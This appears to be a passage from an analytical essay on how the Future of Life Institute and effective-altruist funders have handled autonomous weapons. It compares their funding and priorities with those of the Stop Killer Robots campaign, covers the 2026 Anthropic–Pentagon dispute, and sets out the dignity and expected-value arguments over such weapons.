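Her own writing shows the change. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) writes mostly about software that recommends targets for people to approve, which American and Israeli forces have used in Iran. The two countries claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of that war. Her most interesting point is about the laws of war, which require an army to weigh civilian harm against military advantage for each strike separately. A strike that kills ten civilians can be lawful, and so can each of 1,000 such strikes in a day, which together would kill 10,000 civilians. If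 AI lets an army find targets that quickly, the law could permit slaughter on a scale that its writers never had in mind.

A ban on autonomous weapons would do nothing about this, because an officer approves each strike. Hehir still ends by calling for binding rules that require meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. But if she splits her time between the two problems, autonomous weapons may now get less than one person's full-time work.

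### How prominent are the weapons?

The decline is easiest to see in the Future of Life Institute's public campaigns. At the time, its 2015 and 2017 letters on autonomous weapons were among its best-known work. In March 2023, more than 33,000 people signed its call for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. The institute now counts 134,015 signatures on its 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Signatures are a rough guide, since some letters seek experts and others the general public, but the institute has not promoted anything about autonomous weapons on this scale since the pledge.

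The institute's films changed too. *Artificial Escalation* (2023) shows American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders losing control of a crisis after they build AI into their nuclear command systems. This scenario is closer to the danger that worries Founders Pledge than to the small drones of *Slaughterbots*.

By the autumn of 2026 the institute's website featured four recent projects:

- The Pro-Human AI Declaration is a list of demands from a broad coalition, including criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.
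- The Pro-Human Assembly was a gathering in Washington.
- The AI Safety Index grades companies on their safety practices.
- Protect What's Human is an advertising campaign.

SpaceWar, a military news site, reports that the advertisements cost $8 million and targeted voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. That is about four times the institute's total spending in 2017, the year *Slaughterbots* came out.

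The institute's newsletters follow the same pattern. The September 2026 issue was titled "Dangerously close", which may refer to an appeal by the UN and the Red Cross a week earlier. The appeal warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" on autonomous weapons, as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The October issue led with the Pro-Human Assembly, though it came out three days after the institute announced the results of its own forum on the weapons. The November issue came out 11 days before the review conference in Geneva, the most important meeting on the subject in five years. Its headline was about Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, and none of the other items in its summary concerned weapons.

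Still, the institute's effort probably declined less than its prominence suggests. It became less visible on autonomous weapons partly because it changed its methods. A film is meant to attract as many viewers as possible, whereas advice to a foreign ministry often works best in private.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, 2026).

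Tegmark responded the same day in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026). He praised Anthropic and OpenAI for defending the principle that AI should never kill people without meaningful human control. But he argued that people's safety should not depend on a company's internal policy, and called for fully autonomous weapons to be "prohibited by the US and globally". His reasons, accidental escalation and the spread of cheap weapons to terrorists, were similar to those Aguirre had given in 2020.

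Tegmark's statement is good evidence that the institute had not changed its mind. It is weaker evidence of renewed effort, because a statement takes almost no work and he was reacting to the biggest AI story of the week. Hehir's article five weeks later and the forum in September are stronger evidence, because they took preparation and were not forced by the news.

The dispute may matter more for connecting autonomous weapons to the companies that are trying to build AGI. Since 2018 the institute's campaign on the weapons had been mainly about diplomats and arms manufacturers, while its larger campaigns were about AI companies. Now those companies were arguing with a government about autonomous weapons. The institute spends most of its time on the companies, so it has a new reason to talk about the weapons, even if it never makes them a priority again.

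### Why did the weapons lose ground?

Faster progress in AI best fits the timing of the institute's shift toward advanced AI. The institute called 2023 a "watershed moment" and published its letter asking for a pause that year. Its 2023 grants included $1.86 million to FAR.AI for safety research and $1.4 million to a team testing whether AI models had dangerous abilities. From then on, its biggest public campaigns were about advanced AI. If its leaders came to believe that AGI might arrive within a few years, they would naturally have moved most of their new money to work on advanced AI.

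But this doesn't explain why the weapons work failed to grow along with everything else. The institute spent nearly $29 million more in 2025 than in 2024, and could have tripled its work on the weapons with a small part of that. Perhaps its leaders thought the work was less important. They may also have seen little more to fund, because the best opportunities in this area cost less than those in others. Advertisements in Iowa will not persuade Russia to accept a treaty, regional conferences are cheap, and there are only so many diplomats to advise.

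**The deadlock in Geneva** is a less convincing explanation. The talks had already been stuck for years when the institute worked around them by helping Costa Rica in 2023 and going to Freetown and Vienna in 2024. The failure in November 2026 may prove more discouraging, since the institute had been promoting 2026 as the deadline for a treaty, but it came too late to explain a shift that began in 2023.

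The war in Ukraine could have either hurt or helped the case for a ban. It made drones look indispensable to many armies, but it also made the danger of autonomous weapons much easier to imagine. Most of the institute's diplomatic work came after Russia's full invasion in February 2022, so the war clearly did not put the institute off. Hehir includes Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, among the people calling for strong rules on military AI.

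**A change of donors** helped the weapons work. Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for the early grants, and the institute's staff came after Buterin's gift, which had no conditions attached. The Future of Life Institute's current *Finances* page says that Buterin has no role in its decisions and that it refuses money from AI companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI. Jaan Tallinn, a past donor, has one of the five votes on its board. Nearly all the institute's income comes from a foundation that its own president leads, so it could have spent far more on autonomous weapons without asking any outside donor for permission.

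## What did the ranking and the money tell disarmament groups?

Stop Killer Robots had no visible income from effective altruists, so their decision to put AGI first can't have cost it much money. Its annual reports from 2020 to 2025 name a few sources of money, none of them an effective-altruist funder. The ranking could still have affected whether campaigners saw effective altruists as allies.

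### Who paid for the campaign?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* shows income of $1.38 million in the year to March 2020 and $1.16 million in the next. Foundations provided more than 99% of this in the first year and 97% in the second. Most of the second year's money came from an anonymous group of private donors in Geneva. They gave it to the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, which passed it to Mines Action Canada, the member organization that kept the campaign's accounts. The public gave less than $700 online.

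The campaign ended the year with a surplus despite the fall in income, because the pandemic cut its costs too. Spending on international meetings dropped from $314,000 to $22,000 as governments cancelled their talks.

The money is hard to trace past the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, because a grant in the foundation's name may come from someone else's money. Its *Activity report 2024* (2026) lists funds it runs for individuals, institutions and groups of givers. An effective altruist could be among the anonymous donors, but campaigners can't have drawn conclusions about the movement from its money if they didn't know where the money came from.

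The same foundation provided most of the campaign's funding in the following years, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* and *Annual Report 2022*. The campaign's *Annual Report 2023* also lists a private Japanese donor, United Peace International, which gave again the next year.

Mines Action Canada's *Biennial Report* lists spending of 1.96 million dollars on Stop Killer Robots in the year to March 2024 and 1.83 million in the next, about three quarters of the organization's total spending. It doesn't specify American or Canadian dollars. If they are Canadian, the campaign was spending roughly US$1.3 million to US$1.5 million a year, about as much as before the pandemic. If they are American, its spending had grown by 40% to 50% since then.

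In 2025 the campaign took over its own finances as a Swiss association. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* records income of 1.2 million Swiss francs (about $1.5 million) between August and December, against spending of about 480,000 francs. The Swiss Philanthropy Foundation was again the main source. Some of that income may be money the campaign moved from Canada, so the five-month total is not a sound basis for estimating a full year's income.

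Member organisations do much of the campaign's work, and the campaign supports them with small grants. The grants have shrunk while the membership has grown.

| Year to March | Small grants to members | Member organisations | Grants per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $425,100 | 174 | $2,443 |
| 2022 | $417,000 | 183 | $2,279 |
| 2023 | $309,200 | 232 | $1,333 |
| 2024 | $224,900 | 253 | $889 |
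| 2025 | $232,280 | 274 | $848 |

This doesn't prove that Stop Killer Robots was short of money. The campaign also built up its own staff, including a research team it started at the end of 2021. But it depended heavily on one source of funding and knew this was a weakness. Its *Annual Report 2024* makes finding other donors and securing multi-year funding the priority for 2025.

The Future of Life Institute was the most obvious candidate, since it wanted the same treaty and had money to give away. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials* show $9.2 million in grants in 2023, more than four times what Mines Action Canada spent on the campaign in a year. The campaign does not appear among the grants that the institute lists for 2022, 2023 or 2025. (The lists for 2022 and 2025 are selections, so they could leave out a grant, and the institute's tax data do not name the foreign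 recipients for 2024.)

Some of the listed grants were for related work. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) includes $170,000 to the University of Southern California for a programme that advises film and television writers on subjects such as nuclear and autonomous weapons. That is more than half of what Stop Killer Robots gave all its members in the year to March 2023. In 2023 the institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000, partly to help groups worried about existential risk from AI coordinate their messages. The institute's *2025 Grants* include a faith-based project in Utah and a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project. The institute did pay outside groups for advocacy, but mostly for advocacy about AI in general.

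The known grants for military AI from Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge went to universities, think tanks and unofficial dialogues. Open Philanthropy's first grant to Georgetown University, $55 million for a research centre, equalled 47 years of the campaign's income at its 2020–21 level. The comparison shows how little the campaign would have cost a funder of that size. It doesn't measure how much Open Philanthropy preferred one approach to military AI over another, because the centre studies much more than weapons.

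### Who worked with whom?

Disarmament groups had dealt with the Future of Life Institute since at least 2015, when Article 36 joined Heather Roff's project on meaningful human control. Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* notes that the institute's open letter of January 2015 had already named human control of autonomous weapons as a research priority. The letter came six months before the institute's better-known call for a ban. The institute published the project plan, under which Article 36 was to take the results directly to diplomats.

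Article 36 sits on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots. Its managing director, Richard Moyes, led the campaign as coordinator from March 2021 until January 2024. He had previously worked on a project with the institute's money.

Peter Asaro, now the campaign's vice-chair, used the institute's publicity from the start. His article *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published a week after the July 2015 letter, began with the letter's famous signatories and went on to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Five years later, Aguirre defended the claim in the article's title with figures on the EA Forum.

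*Slaughterbots* brought the two organisations closer. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, Stuart Russell presented the film in Geneva at an event the campaign hosted. Outsiders found it hard to tell the campaign from the film-makers, so the campaign got some of the attention and criticism for a film it had not made. A debate in The Conversation credited the film to the "Campaign Against Killer Robots". One of the debaters, Lee, a specialist in politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, warned that this sort of imagination risked causing panic and distress.

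Digital Trends quoted two campaigners in its coverage of the release of *Slaughterbots*, though both were speaking about the ban rather than the film. Noel Sharkey, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said the campaign was not trying to stifle innovation in AI or ban autonomous systems "in the civilian or military world", and only wanted people to keep control over selecting targets and using force. His reassurance was well timed, since the film could easily have left viewers afraid of AI in general. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, then the campaign's coordinator, said that countries had no time to waste on just talking.

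Each side also promoted the other's appeals. UNA-UK, a member of the campaign, published the institute's 2018 pledge. When the Future of Life Institute (2021) released its sequel to *Slaughterbots*, it asked viewers to sign the treaty petition that Amnesty International had launched with Stop Killer Robots that October. It also announced a panel with Moyes, Russell, Max Tegmark and a Red Cross representative. Stop Killer Robots reported that the petition collected 17,000 signatures in its first four weeks and had just over 20,000 by about the following spring, so the sequel does not seem to have added many.

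Both organisations claim a part in the Costa Rican conference of February 2023. The institute says it advised the government intensively. Stop Killer Robots credits itself and a Costa Rican member organisation, FUNPADEM. FUNPADEM had started earlier, launching a national campaign with the foreign ministry about two years before the conference, when the coalition first funded work in the country. Neither organisation mentions the other, so it is impossible to say which mattered more. But both were evidently helping the same government towards the same end, and 33 states backed the resulting call for a treaty.

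### What could campaigners observe?

Campaigners spoke in public mainly to persuade governments, so their statements are better evidence of what they wanted than of what they thought about effective altruists. What, if anything, they concluded from the ranking has to be inferred from what they could see.

Disarmament groups could get different impressions of effective altruism depending on where they looked. A campaigner who read 80,000 Hours would have found a list of the world's most pressing problems that left out autonomous weapons. One who looked up Open Philanthropy's grants would have found tens of millions of dollars for Washington think tanks. Campaigners at the talks in Geneva, Freetown and Vienna would have met people from the Future of Life Institute pressing for a treaty alongside them.

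The institute's publications gave little sign of its work on autonomous weapons. The policy pages of its 2022 annual report cover the European Union's AI Act, an American bill on catastrophic risks, and technical standards, but never mention autonomous weapons. The report's only indication that the institute had someone working on them is Anna Hehir's job title in the staff list. Yet the Costa Rican conference opened less than two months after the end of 2022. Stop Killer Robots had a staff of only eight in 2021, so another full-time diplomat working for a treaty added considerably to the field, however small her share of the institute's budget.

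A disarmament group could have drawn at least three conclusions from the ranking and the money. It might have decided that effective altruists cared about autonomous weapons only as practice for AGI, that they had sensibly left the humanitarian work to others, or that they had sided with national-security institutions.

### Were the weapons only practice for AGI?

Aguirre listed practice for governing AGI first among his reasons for effective altruists to work on autonomous weapons, so a campaigner who read his post had grounds to suspect the institute's motives. But the wish for practice doesn't explain the institute's choices well. A weapons treaty would be useful practice for AGI mainly if the United States and China joined it, and the institute put much of its effort into conferences in places such as Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, whose governments aren't building AGI. That makes more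 sense if it wanted to protect people from the weapons themselves.

The Future of Life Institute's public arguments for a ban were also about the weapons. It warned that they could make wars easier to start and help terrorists, and that taking people out of the decision to kill conflicted with humanitarian and human rights law. Humanitarian campaigners could have made most of the same arguments. These arguments are weaker evidence than the conferences, because an organisation that wants to persuade diplomats has good reason not to talk about AGI.

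The suspicion fits Open Philanthropy even less well. Its staff barely discussed autonomous weapons, as practice or as anything else.

### Was it a sensible division of labour?

Founders Pledge argued that the largest organisations focused on humanitarian harm and left the strategic risks to others. If so, effective altruists could do more good by funding talks between rival powers and research on nuclear escalation, while campaigners kept working to protect civilians.

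Based on the campaign's accounts, an extra $100,000 would have raised its 2020–21 income by 8.6%. That is within the 2.5% to 10% range for the unofficial diplomacy that Founders Pledge chose to fund. Judging by its central budget alone, the campaign was about as neglected as that diplomacy.

That comparison makes the humanitarian side look more neglected than it is, perhaps by a lot. The campaign's central budget leaves out what members such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch spend on the subject themselves, and the Red Cross also works on it. But nobody seems to have added up this spending before deciding that the humanitarian side didn't need help.

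Some of the campaign's work was also cheap enough to interest donors who care about value for money. Stop Killer Robots says the Swedish branch of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom used its first small grant to produce a 30-page policy paper and won the support of two political parties. Sweden's government later promised to take a leading role in seeking a ban. By the campaign's count, which includes states outside the CCW, the number of states supporting a treaty rose from 90 to 117 in the year to March 2024. If the campaign deserved all the credit, it spent about 73,000 dollars (American or Canadian) for each additional state.

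A sceptical donor would reply that this money was spent on the wrong thing. The campaign was winning over governments that could be persuaded, but the talks in Geneva needed the consent of those that could not. Founders Pledge had a reasonable case for spending its money on the major military powers instead. But that case depends on its view of tractability and how much it feared nuclear war, not on the campaign already having plenty of money.

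The campaign and the Future of Life Institute developed a division of labour. The institute could provide famous scientists and expensive films, while the campaign could bring in diplomats to watch the films and had members in dozens of countries. The term probably doesn't fit the campaign's relationship with the larger funders, because it implies that each side was counting on the other's work. Open Philanthropy, for example, seems to have just had other priorities.

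### Did effective altruists side with the security establishment?

Of the three interpretations, this one would have damaged trust the most, and the grants gave it some support. In September 2020 the United States was among the countries that told the Geneva talks a new treaty would be "premature", according to Stop Killer Robots. Four months later Open Philanthropy gave another $8 million to the centre at Georgetown, which trains people for jobs in the American government. Open Philanthropy also funded CNAS, where Paul Scharre, who thinks bans are unlikely to work, was a senior figure. A campaigner could reasonably have concluded that effective altruists listened to the people who advised opponents of a treaty.

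According to Aguirre, some effective altruists had wanted to stay on good terms with American officials, though his account doesn't establish how common this was. Anyone who took this view had decided that access to those officials was worth more than a campaign the officials disliked.

Taking the government's side would mean doing more than that, such as helping it resist a treaty. But Open Philanthropy wrote that it funded the Georgetown centre and Richard Danzig's outreach partly to persuade security officials, who have power over the weapons, to be more cautious about racing for better technology.

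Campaigners also work with governments. Stop Killer Robots worked with Austria on the 2024 Vienna conference and on events at the UN. It chose states that wanted a treaty, whereas effective-altruist funders mostly chose experts close to the states that would build the weapons. Both approaches are weak because the campaign's partners can't make the United States give anything up, and American officials can hear a think tank's advice and still buy the weapons.

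The larger effective-altruist funders therefore seem to have favoured national-security institutions as a way to influence policy, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they shared those institutions' opposition to a treaty.

### Dignity and expected value

More money would have removed some reasons for suspicion, but the campaigners and most effective altruists would still have objected to different things.

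In November 2020 the campaign adopted a new vision statement. It opposes autonomous killing by police and border guards as well as by soldiers, and wants a world "in which we respect each other's inherent dignity". It also wants to counter "digital dehumanisation", the term Stop Killer Robots uses for technology that reduces people to stereotypes, labels or "a pattern of 1's and 0's". An autonomous weapon that targets people is the extreme case, because it turns a person into data and then kills on the basis of that data.

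Suppose that soldiers clearing a town would kill ten civilians by mistake, and that an autonomous weapon would kill six. Bogosian would count four lives saved. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity can accept those figures and still think the weapon should not be used, because nobody considered any of the six as a human being before they died. The same objection applies to the enemy soldiers the weapon killed lawfully. An effective altruist can answer that the four survivors have dignity too, and that being alive matters more to them than how the decision was made. Better data on accuracy would not settle this disagreement.

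Better estimates of AGI risk wouldn't answer the moral objection to autonomous weapons either. If a type of killing is wrong in itself, it stays wrong however many people another technology might kill. Wareham called a ban "a legal necessity, moral imperative and ethical obligation" in the campaign's 2020 report. That describes a duty, and people don't usually rank their duties by expected value. A donor with limited money has to rank them somehow, which is the best argument for the effective altruists' approach, but a coalition that exists to campaign against one type of weapon has already chosen its cause.

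The two groups also mean different things by "losing control". People who worry about AGI mostly fear a machine that stops doing what its makers intended, whereas digital dehumanisation can happen even when the machine works as intended. If researchers found a way to make AI follow instructions, the danger from AGI would be much smaller, but the campaign would still object to an army that told its AI to hunt people.

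Disarmament groups and effective altruists can misunderstand each other even when they use the same words. In its 2021 report the campaign called autonomous weapons an "urgent and existential threat to humanity". An effective altruist would read "existential" as a claim about extinction and ask for the probability. The campaign probably used the word more loosely, to mean a threat to the way people treat one another.

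The films show the same contrast. *Slaughterbots* frightens viewers with what swarms of drones could do to a city. The campaign's own documentary, *Immoral Code* (2022), is about whether it is ever acceptable to take a life and whether a computer could know the difference. It had more than 150,000 views on YouTube within about a year and screenings in over 20 countries.

In 2025 the campaign widened its mandate to cover systems that recommend targets, and its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, described a "pipeline of harm" that begins when somebody collects personal data without consent. The Future of Life Institute's Hehir was also moving from autonomous weapons to targeting software at about this time, so both organisations now work on the two subjects. The campaign took up targeting software out of concern about surveillance and discrimination, rather than fear of superintelligence.

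The coalition's members don't agree on everything either. Sharkey said in 2017 that the coalition did not want to ban all military use of autonomous systems. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which sat on the steering committee until 2024, opposes all military AI. The coalition announced its new committee without explaining why the League was no longer on it.

This disagreement affects how campaigners would judge the work that effective altruists did fund. Sharkey's position is compatible with rules to stop two navies' autonomous boats from starting a war by accident, since he objected only to machines that choose their own targets and attack them. An organisation that opposes all military AI could see the same rules as help for navies that want to keep their autonomous boats. The League would still have had grounds to object to the boats even if Founders Pledge had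 explained its reasons perfectly and given the campaign a generous grant.
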